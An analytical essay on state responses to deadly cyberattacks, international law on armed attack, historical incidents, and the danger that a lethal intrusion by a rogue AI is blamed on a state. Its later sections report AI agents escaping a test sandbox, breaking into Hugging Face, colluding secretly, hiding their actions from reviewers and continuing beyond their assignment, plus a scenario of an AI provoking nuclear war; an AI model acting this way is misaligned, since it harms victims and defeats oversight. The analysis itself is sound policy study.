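RAND has since run exercises in Europe, but they offer only a rough comparison. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals used a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks, so there was no hostile state to retaliate against. The officials debated whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and afterwards they wanted governments to agree on thresholds in advance. Officials would probably agree quickly that a sudden attack that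 killed 26 people was a crisis, but they might not if hospital deaths rose slowly.

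## What states say about deaths, and what they did when people died

After RAND's European exercises, officials wanted governments to agree in advance on when a cyberattack becomes a national crisis. Governments have partly done this by publishing statements on when international law would let them answer a cyberattack with force. The statements treat deaths as important but don't specify how many would justify force. Governments' responses when rockets, torpedoes and missiles killed people are a better guide to their behaviour, and are much less consistent than the statements.

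### Use of force and armed attack

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against each other, and Article 51 preserves their right to defend themselves "if an armed attack occurs". Most governments treat only the gravest uses of force as armed attacks, so a state can suffer an illegal use of force without gaining the right to fight back. It may still expel diplomats or take countermeasures, which would normally break an international obligation but are lawful when used to make the offender stop.

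This distinction comes from a 1986 judgment of the International Court of Justice, *Nicaragua v. United States*. The United States had armed and trained rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. As Schmitt and Pakkam (2024) explain in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, the court considered this support a use of force, but it reserved "armed attack" for the gravest cases, which it identified by their "scale and effects". A large raid by foreign troops would usually qualify, but a brief clash between border patrols might not, even if someone was shot.

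The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) applies the same test to cyber operations. Legal experts wrote it at the invitation of CCDCOE, and many governments rely on it, though it is not legally binding. Under its rules, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one. Scale and effects also determine whether it is an armed attack. If hackers made two passenger trains collide, a lawyer would ask how the law would treat saboteurs who had moved the points by hand. For less obvious cases, the manual lists factors such as how severe the harm was, how soon it followed, how directly the operation caused it and whether a military was involved. Severity is the only factor that can settle the matter by itself.

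Schmitt and Pakkam found that every state that had addressed the question judged cyber operations by their consequences, whatever the means. In 2018 the British government argued that if a hostile state interfered with a nuclear reactor and caused widespread loss of life, this would be an armed attack even if the state used computers to do it. Leaders may still respond less harshly to a cyberattack than to a bombing, but they can't claim that the law treats deaths from the two differently.

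The United States has the most military options of any country and also claims the lowest legal threshold for using them. It sees no gap between a use of force and an armed attack. In its view, any illegal use of force may justify self-defence, as long as the response is necessary and proportionate. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, which summarises a 2026 CCDCOE paper, describes the United States as the outlier on this point.

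### Whether anyone has to die

By April 2024, over thirty states had individually published their views on how international law applies in cyberspace (Visek 2024, *International Law and Cyberspace*). The 55 members of the African Union had also adopted a joint position. The National (2026) puts the total at more than 100 states. Governments disagree on whether an armed attack requires death, injury or damage, according to the texts collected in CCDCOE's *Self-defence*.

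| State and year | Role of death, injury or physical damage in an armed attack |
|---|---|
| Finland, 2020 | Necessary, though the damage must be substantial and there is no minimum number of deaths |
| Singapore, 2021 | Sufficient if equivalent to a conventional armed attack, but not always necessary |
| Germany, 2021 | Relevant to what is partly a political decision, even if the deaths are indirect |
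| Ireland, 2023 | Physical damage may not be necessary, but only exceptional operations would qualify |

The EU adopted a common declaration in November 2024, which also covers Finland, Germany and Ireland. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU Council approves a declaration on the application of international law to cyberspace*, a cyberattack counts as an armed attack only if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional one. That leaves a lot of room for national differences.

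Suppose hackers shut down a country's power grid for three weeks in mild weather, and nobody is hurt. Under Finland's 2020 position, this would be an armed attack only if it also caused substantial material damage. Singapore might consider it an armed attack, because its government gives a sustained, long-term outage of critical infrastructure as an example of one. France is the only state to have clearly accepted that economic damage alone can be enough.

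Suppose a cyberattack cuts off heating in January and a dozen people die over the following week. Germany explicitly counts deaths caused indirectly. The United States refers to operations that "proximately result in death", a narrower phrase that leaves more room to argue about whether a heart attack in a cold flat counts. Even if lawyers agreed that the hackers had caused all 12 deaths, they would still have to decide whether 12 were enough to make the operation an armed attack. The Dutch government notes that not every border incident involving weapons is an armed attack, so a cyberattack that kills a few people may not always be one either.

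France and Singapore accept that a government can add up the harm from several operations when judging whether they amount to an armed attack, if the same attacker, or attackers acting together, carried them out. This could matter for hospital ransomware, which seems to kill about one Medicare patient per attack. Fifty such attacks might together amount to an armed attack if one intelligence service carried them out, but not if unconnected criminals did.

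At NATO's 2023 summit in Vilnius, the allies agreed that a cyberattack, or several taken together, "could reach the level of armed attack" and lead them to invoke Article 5, which they would decide case by case. Each ally would then take "such action as it deems necessary", with or without armed force.

An operation that falls below all these thresholds can still be illegal. Visek reports that most states with published positions consider sufficiently harmful cyber operations violations of sovereignty. Japan, for example, says that causing a loss of functionality at medical institutions may be such a violation. A government whose hospitals are attacked can therefore accuse another state of breaking the law without claiming a right to go to war.

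Governments' published positions are weak evidence of what they would do. In 2019 France noted that no state had ever classified a cyberattack against it as an armed attack, although some of the Tallinn experts thought Stuxnet had been one. Governments also seem to prefer some vagueness. The National reports that objections led to the removal of a proposed sentence clarifying when a cyber operation amounts to a use of force.

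### Late evidence and the wrong country

The law also restricts when a victim can respond and how sure it must be. Self-defence must be necessary, so a state may use force only if it cannot stop or prevent an attack another way. The force must also be proportionate, which limits how much the state may use. A victim may answer a cyberattack with missiles, but not solely to punish the attacker.

This makes slow attribution a legal problem as well as a political one. If hackers blew up a refinery in August and investigators identified them in December, with no sign of another attack, the victim state would struggle to show that airstrikes were necessary. In practice, though, a government can describe the explosion as part of a continuing campaign and its strikes as a way to prevent the next attack.

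The Dutch government says both the source of an attack and the culprit must be "sufficiently certain" before the victim answers with force, but it does not put a percentage on that certainty. ComplexDiscovery notes that international law does not oblige a government to publish its evidence, though Germany says that a state claiming self-defence must explain its decision comprehensibly to the UN Security Council. A government could therefore go to war over secret intelligence that outsiders cannot check.

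A dispute over Iranian oil platforms shows how a court might judge such a case. In April 1988 a mine damaged an American frigate, the USS Samuel B. Roberts, in the Persian Gulf, injuring ten sailors but killing none. The Americans found other mines nearby whose serial numbers matched Iranian ones. Four days after the explosion, US forces attacked two Iranian oil platforms and fought Iran's navy. In 2003 the International Court of Justice called the evidence from the mines "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and rejected the American claim of self-defence. That evidence was better than a government might have in the first days after a cyberattack, and the ruling came 15 years after the US attacks, too late to affect the decision to launch them. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake would excuse an attack on an innocent country.

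A lethal operation might also come from a company's computers in a country whose government knew nothing about it. The company's actions legally count as the state's only if the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Otherwise, governments disagree about what the victim state may do. Brazil and the African Union hold that only an armed attack attributable to a state can justify self-defence, and France generally agrees. The United States, Germany, Denmark and Poland hold that private groups can also carry out armed attacks.

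The United States claims a right to use force against a private group on another country's territory if the government there is "unwilling or unable" to stop the group's attack. According to Schmitt and Pakkam, it also accepts that the victim state must first make a reasonable effort to get that government's consent, and must target only the attackers unless the government is also responsible. On this view, the victim might be allowed to destroy a data centre that the host government refused to switch off, but not to bomb the host's air force to punish it for poor regulation. France and Brazil reject even the strike on the data centre.

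The host government may have a duty of its own. Most NATO allies with published positions say that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for wrongful cyber operations, but Britain and the United States do not think this is yet binding law in cyberspace. A government does not breach this rule if it had no idea what a company's machines were doing. Once the victim has told the government, it can no longer claim ignorance, and a long delay in cutting off the machines could look like complicity.

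### Proposals for a firmer line

Some experts want a clearer standard than the law provides. Sven Herpig, who wrote Interface's guide, proposes seven "red flags" that mark a state's cyber operation as irresponsible. He lists physical harm, injury or death first and calls it the clearest, though he gives all seven equal weight. The harm does not have to be intended or direct. If a state's hackers disrupted a hospital's computers and one patient died because treatment was delayed, the death would count as a red flag, even though few lawyers would call the operation an armed attack.

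His last red flag is a loss of control, such as releasing malware that spreads by itself without a reliable way to stop it. Herpig thinks governments should respond firmly to any red flag once they have identified the attacker with enough confidence, and should rarely let one pass, because silence makes such behaviour seem normal. A firm response can be a public accusation, sanctions or an indictment, with military force only in extreme cases. His proposal could therefore make governments respond more often to deaths without making war much more likely.

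Herpig consulted dozens of practitioners and researchers, but no government has adopted his list. As of December 2025, he had found no operation publicly and directly linked to the first flag. That fits the hospital evidence, because criminals carried out the attacks involved in the best documented deaths, and Herpig's list covers only state-backed operations.

The Help Net Security opinion piece *Will cyber saber-rattling drive us to destruction?* suggests that governments should promise not to use military force unless a cyberattack directly kills someone. It warns that a government that keeps threatening force may feel obliged to use it, and points to remarks like President Biden's in 2021 that a "real shooting war" with a major power would probably follow a serious cyber breach.

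The suggested promise would turn the lethality threshold into official policy. It would reduce the danger of a war over stolen data while leaving leaders free not to retaliate after a death. However, rivals would know that they could wreck a power grid without fear of bombing if they were careful about casualties. Hurel and Mott (2025), in *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, recommend a balance between ambiguity and credible signals. That is probably closer to what governments will do, but the recommendation does not specify where the balance lies. The top category in Britain's scale of cyber incidents includes those that cause loss of life, but an incident can also qualify through severe economic or social consequences alone.

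### Eight incidents outside cyberspace

Governments have often had to respond to deaths from ordinary weapons. This table compares selected incidents, some with retaliation and some without. Because they are not a representative sample, the share that ended in force cannot be used to estimate how often deaths lead to war.

| Incident | Deaths | When someone was blamed | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
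| Explosion on the USS Maine, 1898 | 266 | An inquiry blamed a mine after five weeks, but named no culprit | War against Spain |
| Bombing of a Berlin nightclub, 1986 | 3 | Libya, within ten days | US airstrikes on Libya |
| Bombing of Pan Am Flight 103, 1988 | 270 | Two Libyans charged after almost three years | Sanctions and a criminal trial |
| Sinking of the South Korean warship Cheonan, 2010 | 46 | North Korea, after eight weeks | Trade restrictions and a complaint to the UN |
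| Shooting down of flight MH17, 2014 | 298 | Russia, formally after almost four years | Sanctions and prosecutions |
| Shooting down of a US drone, June 2019 | 0 | Iran admitted it the same day | Airstrikes called off, cyber operation |
| Rocket attack on a base in Iraq, December 2019 | 1 | An Iranian-backed militia, within two days | US airstrikes |
| Drone attack on a base in Jordan, January 2024 | 3 | Iranian-backed militias, the same day | US airstrikes |

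The number of deaths clearly does not explain the responses. One death in Iraq led to airstrikes, while nearly 300 on MH17 did not.

### American deaths and American strikes

The attacks in Iraq come closest to a fair test of how a death changes a state's response. In the autumn of 2019 militias repeatedly fired rockets at bases that housed Americans, but no Americans died and the United States did not bomb the militias. On 27 December rockets hit a base near Kirkuk and killed an American contractor. Two days later US aircraft struck five sites belonging to Kataib Hezbollah, the militia that Washington blamed, and killed about 25 people. Within a week of the contractor's death, a US drone killed Qassem Soleimani, Iran's most powerful general, but by then a crowd had also attacked the American embassy in Baghdad.

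Whether a rocket kills anyone depends partly on luck, so the earlier attacks are a useful comparison. The comparison is imperfect because the December attack was unusually large, with more than 30 rockets. American officials had also warned in 2019 that the death of even one American would bring a military response, so a president who ignored such a death would have weakened his own threat.

Iran's reply to the killing of Soleimani is evidence of how a state responds when an attack kills nobody. In January 2020 Iran openly fired ballistic missiles at bases housing Americans in Iraq. Doctors later diagnosed brain injuries in more than 100 of them, but President Trump did not strike back. That decision was much easier because nobody had died. But Iran had also warned the Iraqi government beforehand, and both sides seemed to want the fighting to end.

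Trump had already distinguished between people and machines when Iran shot down the American drone in June 2019, saying that a pilot on board would have made "a big, big difference". Officers in Lin-Greenberg's drone games reasoned similarly. An Iranian commander claimed that his forces could have shot down a crewed American plane nearby but chose not to. If that is true, at least one attacker also believed that deaths would change the response.

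The attack in Jordan supports a weaker conclusion, because the deaths there made American strikes much larger but did not start them. Between October 2023 and late January 2024, militias attacked American forces in the region more than 160 times. The United States answered some of those attacks with limited airstrikes, although no American had yet died from enemy fire. On 28 January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. Five days later the United States hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria.

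In October 2023 an American contractor in Iraq died of a heart problem while sheltering during a false alarm. When the United States bombed two sites in Syria a week later, the Pentagon listed this death among the results of the militias' attacks. A government that already has reasons to strike may therefore also count indirect deaths from a cyberattack, such as those caused by a failed heating system. The case does not show that an indirect death would be enough on its own to prompt a strike.

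The 2019 and 2024 attacks killed Americans on military bases, and the United States had aircraft nearby. The victims of MH17 were civilians, about two thirds of them Dutch. The Netherlands, Malaysia and Australia lost the most people but could not have fought Russia alone, while the United States, which had the military power, lost almost nobody. The response to a lethal cyberattack may depend heavily on whether the victims' country can retaliate itself or would have to persuade its allies to do so.

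### How quickly governments settled on a culprit

Two bombings linked to Libya show how much timing can matter. In April 1986 a bomb in a Berlin nightclub fatally injured two American soldiers and a Turkish woman. The United States had intercepted messages between Libya and its embassy in East Berlin, and bombed Libya ten days after the attack. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people, including 190 Americans. Suspicion first fell on a Palestinian group and on Iran, whose motive seemed obvious because an American warship had shot down an Iranian airliner that July.

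American and Scottish prosecutors did not charge two Libyans with the Lockerbie bombing until November 1991. The United States then pursued sanctions and a trial. If it had bombed Iran in the first weeks after Lockerbie, it would have attacked a country that its prosecutors never charged. The delay may also have weakened the demand for force against Libya, though the political situation had changed by then.

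On 26 March 2010 an explosion sank the South Korean warship Cheonan and killed 46 sailors. Investigators from South Korea and four other countries took eight weeks to conclude that a North Korean torpedo had sunk it. South Korea cut off most trade with North Korea and took the case to the UN Security Council, which condemned the attack without saying who had carried it out. North Korea denied responsibility.

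That November, North Korean artillery shelled the South Korean island of Yeonpyeong and killed four people. South Korean marines fired back within about 15 minutes. The death toll was much lower than in the earlier attack by the same enemy, but the source of the shells was clear without an investigation, and the marines had an immediate military reason to shoot because they were under attack. Critics still thought the response too weak, and the defence minister resigned. Restraint after one deadly attack may therefore make restraint after the next one harder.

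Most cyberattacks look more like the sinking of the Cheonan than the shelling of Yeonpyeong, because the attacker is not immediately clear. Governments took months or years to formally blame Russia for the attacks on Polish energy sites and the Saudi refinery. But when leaders assign blame quickly, it may be partly because they want to retaliate. Leaders who want to avoid a war can wait for another laboratory report instead of acting on the evidence they have.

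States that assign blame quickly can also get it wrong. After the American strikes of December 2019, Iraqi officials told reporters that they suspected the Islamic State of firing the rockets near Kirkuk. American officials stood by their intelligence. If the Iraqis were right, the United States and Iran came close to war over an attack by the Islamic State, which was an enemy of both.

### Strong opponents and apparent accidents

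The governments that held back after many deaths often faced a dangerous opponent. North Korean artillery can reach the Seoul area, where about half of South Korea's people live, and Russia has thousands of nuclear weapons. Libya, which the United States bombed in 1986, had little chance of striking back. After the deaths in Jordan, the United States blamed groups that Iran armed and funded, and it bombed militia and Iranian military sites in Iraq and Syria but not Iran itself. A government can sometimes satisfy the demand for retaliation by hitting a weaker partner of the state it blames, but after a cyberattack there may be no such partner.

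Apparent accidents also seem to draw milder responses. Militaries shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, an Iranian one in 1988 and a Ukrainian one in 2020, killing 735 people in total. As with MH17, none of the countries that lost citizens openly used military force in response. In most of these cases, the attackers had mistaken the plane for a military threat, or claimed they had. Dutch judges concluded in 2022 that the people who shot down MH17 had probably meant to hit a Ukrainian military aircraft.

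The airliner cases suggest that an attacker who credibly admits a mistake could avoid retaliation, even after hundreds of deaths. Hackers whose malware spread further than planned might be able to say credibly that they made a mistake. But they would also have to admit the attack, which governments have usually refused to do. Iran took three days to admit that its forces had shot down the Ukrainian plane in 2020.

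### A war without a proven culprit

The battleship Maine exploded in Havana harbour on 15 February 1898, while Cuba was fighting for independence from Spain. A US naval inquiry decided that a mine had set off the ship's ammunition, but it could not determine who had laid it. Within ten weeks of the explosion, the United States was at war with Spain. In 1976 a study led by Admiral Hyman Rickover concluded that the cause was probably a fire in one of the ship's coal bunkers. Later researchers found that a mine was still possible.

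The deaths were only one cause of the war. Many Americans already wanted to help the Cuban rebels, newspapers had described Spanish cruelty for years, and Spain was a weak opponent with a valuable colony close to Florida. President McKinley was reluctant to fight, but the explosion made war much harder for him to avoid. Some of the other cases that ended in force also followed earlier quarrels. The United States had fought Libyan forces at sea only weeks before the nightclub bombing, and by December 2019 it had been trying to weaken Iran for more than a year. South Korea and the Netherlands had no comparable wish for a confrontation.

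In his message to Congress that April, McKinley did not claim to know who had destroyed the Maine. He argued that, whatever the external cause, the explosion proved that Spain could not keep an American ship safe in a harbour it controlled. His argument relied on Spain's failure to prevent the deaths, whether or not a Spaniard had ordered them.

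## A lethal intrusion by a rogue AI that is blamed on a state

After the Maine exploded, investigators had to decide whether a mine or an accident was the cause, and nobody could prove who might have laid a mine. Investigators of a lethal cyberattack must now also consider whether an AI system acted without orders from any government. No public account describes an AI killing someone by breaking into a computer, but in 2026 AI systems broke into several real companies and a government portal.

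### Intrusions by AI systems in 2026

The best documented case of an intrusion by a rogue AI began in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The models worked as agents, programs that carry out long tasks without a person approving each step, in an environment that was meant to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI reports that on 8 July agents got out by exploiting a flaw in the service that supplied them with software. They then looked for the test's answers on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

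Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets on Hugging Face's live platform. They went from one worker to administrator access across several computer clusters in less than 13 hours, and they downloaded four private code repositories. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, investigated the agents' behaviour separately. According to *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Basu, 2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had met on a secret message board, that about 700 had joined the attack, and that none of the agents had alerted OpenAI.

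Hugging Face announced the intrusion before it knew whose agents were responsible. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole operation, but it did not know which model the system used. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement and did not accuse any state.

| July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 | OpenAI's agents reach the internet |
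| 11 to 13 | The agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an AI agent system of unknown origin |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity on its own network |
| 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

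For at least four days, Hugging Face knew that an AI was responsible for the intrusion but not whose it was. OpenAI did not know either, so if a reporter had asked on 17 July whether its models had done it, the company could have denied it in good faith. Hugging Face learned whose AI it was about ten days after the intrusion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

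The two companies solved the case by comparing evidence. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had left on an outside service, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because an intruder had taken them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. Cyber attribution usually takes longer, but both companies were American and wanted an answer. Had a Chinese laboratory's agents attacked an American power company, the laboratory would probably have needed its government's permission to share such files, and American officials might not have believed them.

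Other AI companies had similar incidents. The law professor Deven Desai, in *The ‘WarGames’ problem* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026), lists four companies hacked by Anthropic's Claude and three by Google's Gemini. In September Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that it had told its models they were in a simulation, but that a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

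British government testers also had trouble in July, when the AI Security Institute ran an exercise 122 times. The institute's *Incident Report* describes ten runs in which an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

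In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

No public account of these intrusions mentions damaged equipment, a loss of power or heat, an injury, or a victim who first blamed a foreign state. But most of this information comes from the AI companies themselves, and Desai cites a report that they are still investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

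### Tests on simulated industrial controls

The AI Security Institute has a simulated attack on an industrial control system called Cooling Tower, which has seven steps, according to The Decoder. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview could not complete it, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later failed as well. Both got stuck on ordinary computers before they reached the controls, so the institute warned against concluding that Mythos Preview was bad at attacking industrial equipment. By May, the institute found, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model started with access to it.

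Newer models are much better at breaking into ordinary company networks. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulation, in every completed run. Zero Energy has stronger security than the earlier simulated networks, and the institute had not planted a way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. However, the testers had disabled the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave it a head start. Zero Energy also simulates a company network rather than a power plant.

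Private companies have tested models on industrial systems more directly. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models met every objective in eight industrial scenarios in an isolated laboratory at the consultancy Booz Allen. The models got from the edge of a network to its industrial controls in just over 16 minutes and moved physical equipment.

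*AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the security company Frenos asked ten models to plan attacks on industrial systems, and three produced a working plan in roughly 90% of attempts. The best American model with freely downloadable weights succeeded in 5.2% of attempts, and the best foreign one in 36.2%. Frenos did not identify the models, and a plan is easier to produce than a successful attack.

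An experiment at another security company, Forescout, went less smoothly. Researchers used Claude to adapt an attack on one industrial controller to a different controller model. The work took hours, cost hundreds of dollars and left the controller unusable, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars*. With the same result, an intruder who wanted covert control of a pump would have failed but would still have disabled its controller.

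A rogue AI could therefore plausibly cause a physical effect, at least at a poorly defended site. Killing people is harder, because the hackers behind Triton needed control of both the plant and its safety system to cause a disaster on demand. The published results do not show whether an AI could do that at a real refinery with alert operators.

### An attacker with no country to protect

An AI may not share the fear of retaliation that can restrain a state's hackers. One agent in the Hugging Face attack chose not to delete or reboot the company's systems, citing "huge ethical risks", but it kept using the access it had gained. Many other agents wrote that attacking real companies was outside their assignment but continued anyway. Training can apparently give an AI some scruples, but relying on them to protect a hospital would be rash.

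An AI might also mistake real people for part of a test. A hacker in a military exercise can shut down an imaginary hospital without hurting anyone, and an AI that concludes it is in a simulation could shut down a real one. Anthropic judged that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

The deaths could easily be accidental. In early July OpenAI's agents used the company's software supply service so heavily that it stopped working, although they needed it themselves. Industrial equipment can be more fragile than such a service. Sabin notes that it can react badly to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attack may disrupt an essential service. A few hundred agents searching a water company's network for a password might stop the pumps by accident. Investigators who found the intrusion would probably assume that it was meant to cut off the city's water.

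Governments also tend to look for a message in an attack. If a power station failed two days after the victim imposed trade sanctions on a rival, officials would naturally connect the two events. A rival that had ordered the attack could offer to stop in return for lighter sanctions, but an innocent one could only offer to help find the culprit. It could not safely promise that the attacks would end, because it would seem to have lied if another one followed, and officials would take any halt as a sign that it had been responsible.

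Retaliation would not teach the AI restraint either. The tacit limits that some scholars see between rival states depend on each side learning what the other will tolerate. Bombing a country might make its government more careful with its own hackers or AI companies, but an AI already outside human control would have no reason to take the bombing as a warning.

A truthful denial would not help the accused state much. Suppose a government is 88% sure that a rival is guilty, and that guilty states deny such attacks 95% of the time while innocent states always do. After hearing the denial, the government should still be about 87% sure. These figures are invented, but similar ones give much the same result because guilty states deny almost as often as innocent ones.

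The accused state would need to offer evidence that a guilty state could not easily fake. For example, it could open its companies' records to foreign investigators or let them watch while it shut machines down. Governments dislike doing this because the records may reveal secrets, and the victim could still suspect forgery. Even authentic records might mislead. In the Hugging Face case, agents developed a way to appear to run one command while running another, which altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood examined.

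The intrusions of 2026 also gave guilty states a better excuse. A government that had ordered an attack could now claim that an AI had escaped from a laboratory, and many people would believe it. Proof that an AI agent carried out the attack would not show whether a state had ordered it, because states can use AI agents too. Hugging Face established within days that the intruder was an AI, but could not tell from that whether anyone had sent it.

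### Ordering, sheltering and failing to prevent

"China was behind it" could mean three quite different accusations after an attack by an AI.

| Accusation | What would have to be true | Closest real case |
|---|---|---|
| The state did it | Officials ordered or approved the attack | Russia and NotPetya |
| The state sheltered it | Officials knew that the AI was operating from their territory and let it continue | Countries that tolerate ransomware gangs |
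| The state let its company's system do it | Officials failed to make a company control a dangerous AI | The Australian Medicare breach |

If the AI really was rogue, the claim that a state carried out the intrusion is false. Whether a state sheltered the AI depends on what its officials knew and when. The location of the machines shows little by itself, because an AI can use computers in countries that have no connection with its developer. OpenAI's agents sent some of their traffic through an application that a customer had put on Modal, an American cloud service, without the consent of Modal or the customer. A country could end up hosting a rogue AI simply because it has many data centres.

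The accusation of failing to control a company may be partly deserved. Desai objects to the phrase "going rogue" because it suggests the developers could have done little to prevent it. In his view, a company that does not specify what its software may do should not be surprised when the software tries everything. Jake Williams, a security expert quoted by Tom's Hardware, similarly called the escape of OpenAI's agents a control failure.

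OpenAI's own account supports much of this criticism. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the research network, and the staff on call decided the test did not have to stop. On 5 July the company found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the software supply service. It fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. The agents reached the internet the next day. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

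Desai is persuasive about responsibility, but the developers could have been negligent and still not have controlled what their agents were doing at the time. Hugging Face could reasonably have demanded compensation from OpenAI. If the agents had instead shut down a hospital in another country, that country could also have asked why the American government had allowed such a test, but it would have had no good reason to think the White House had ordered an attack on its patients.

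In one example of blame for negligence, Australia's government responded to the breach by complaining publicly and working on tougher rules for AI. Australia is a close American ally, though, and the effects were minor. The news broke while China's president, Xi Jinping, was visiting Washington. In The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), Cory Alpert argued that the breach had raised, for the first time, the prospect of AI systems causing hostile actions with no political decision behind them. If a Chinese company's agent had breached an American government portal that week, some members of Congress would surely have doubted that it was an accident.

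### An AI as the third party in a nuclear crisis

Strategists have long worried about catalytic nuclear war, in which a third party draws two nuclear powers into a conflict. The third party is usually a smaller state, an ally or a terrorist group with something to gain. *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (Panda, 2026) argues that it could also be a "self-sovereign" AI, which earns or steals enough money to pay for its own computing. Such an AI would be much harder to shut down because it would not depend on one company's data centre.

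In Panda's most deliberate scenario, two nuclear powers try to regulate the computing that such an AI relies on. The AI attacks one of them and makes the other look responsible, so that they fight each other and leave it alone. It might also send false messages between the two governments, or pay a militia to start shooting near a disputed border. In another scenario, it poses online as a human analyst of missile programmes. Once it has a strong record of accuracy, it waits for a crisis and publishes false evidence that one side has moved its nuclear warheads.

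In other versions, the AI could cause a crisis by accident. It might break into sensitive systems for some ordinary purpose, such as getting more computing power, and the two governments might misunderstand what had happened. Even if one government discovered the AI, Panda warns, frightened officials might believe that the other government controlled it.

The accidental versions are easier to believe than the deliberate one. The deliberate plan would require an AI to predict how two governments would react to a fake attack, which experienced diplomats often get wrong. An AI that needs electricity and data centres would also have a strong reason to avoid a nuclear war, and Panda himself expects reasonably well-aligned agents not to seek one. By contrast, the agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into computers for a trivial purpose and left the victim unsure who was responsible. For an accident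 like that to become dangerous, the intrusion would still have to hit something vital during a serious crisis, and both governments would have to fail to clear up the misunderstanding.

Some sceptics think that such scenarios draw attention away from a more immediate danger. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that predictions of AI ending humanity remain vague, even though people relying on a faulty AI recently brought the United States close to a clash with China. He compares the companies' tests to a guided missile that veered off course after humans had launched it. Biddle is right that an AI can cause a war without having any ambitions. The near-clash he describes also makes misattribution more worrying, because officials were preparing to use force on the basis of a false belief.

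### The ship that was not carrying nuclear parts

CNN broke the story on 18 September 2026 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). In the spring, during the war with Iran, a report had circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship. According to Ynet's summary of CNN's account, *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air.

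An analyst at US Special Operations Command had put intelligence about the ship's cargo into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which commanders are used to trusting. Officials did not examine it more closely until shortly before the planned operation, when they discovered how it had been written and called the operation off.

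CNN relied on four anonymous sources, as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes, and did not establish what the ship was carrying. One source said that the intelligence report "almost started a war", but this is a guess about how China would have reacted to a boarding. China might have responded with only an angry protest. The case is better evidence that a false belief can bring a government close to using force than that it can bring two countries close to war.

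The mistake got that far even though no one had died. After a lethal cyberattack, officials would be angrier and under more public pressure. They might also check the evidence more carefully, because bombing a country is a much bigger decision than boarding a ship. In the Chinese ship case, the check happened at the last minute, and it is not clear what prompted it.

Investigators of an AI attack would probably depend on AI themselves. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, finishing in hours what would normally take days. METR and Redwood also relied on AI agents, and found that they sometimes missed evidence or were confidently wrong. Such an error could end up in a polished report to a president about who had attacked the country. Speed would still be valuable, because suspecting the wrong party can do less harm if investigators clear them within a day.

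### How sure a government would need to be

Sandeep Baliga, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Alexander Wolitzky (2020) study this kind of decision in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*. In their model, several possible attackers face one defender, who sees an unreliable signal of who attacked and wants to punish only the guilty party. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others have less to fear and become more aggressive too.

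A rogue AI could also weaken deterrence between states, even if it never attacked anyone. Once governments regard AI systems as plausible culprits, they suspect hostile states a little less, so those states can attack with less fear of punishment.

A simpler calculation shows how deaths and doubt interact in a single decision. Let p be the probability that the suspected state is guilty. Let G be the gain from punishing the culprit, and L the loss from striking an innocent country. If doing nothing counts as zero, retaliation is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average. This is positive when:

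p > L / (G + L)

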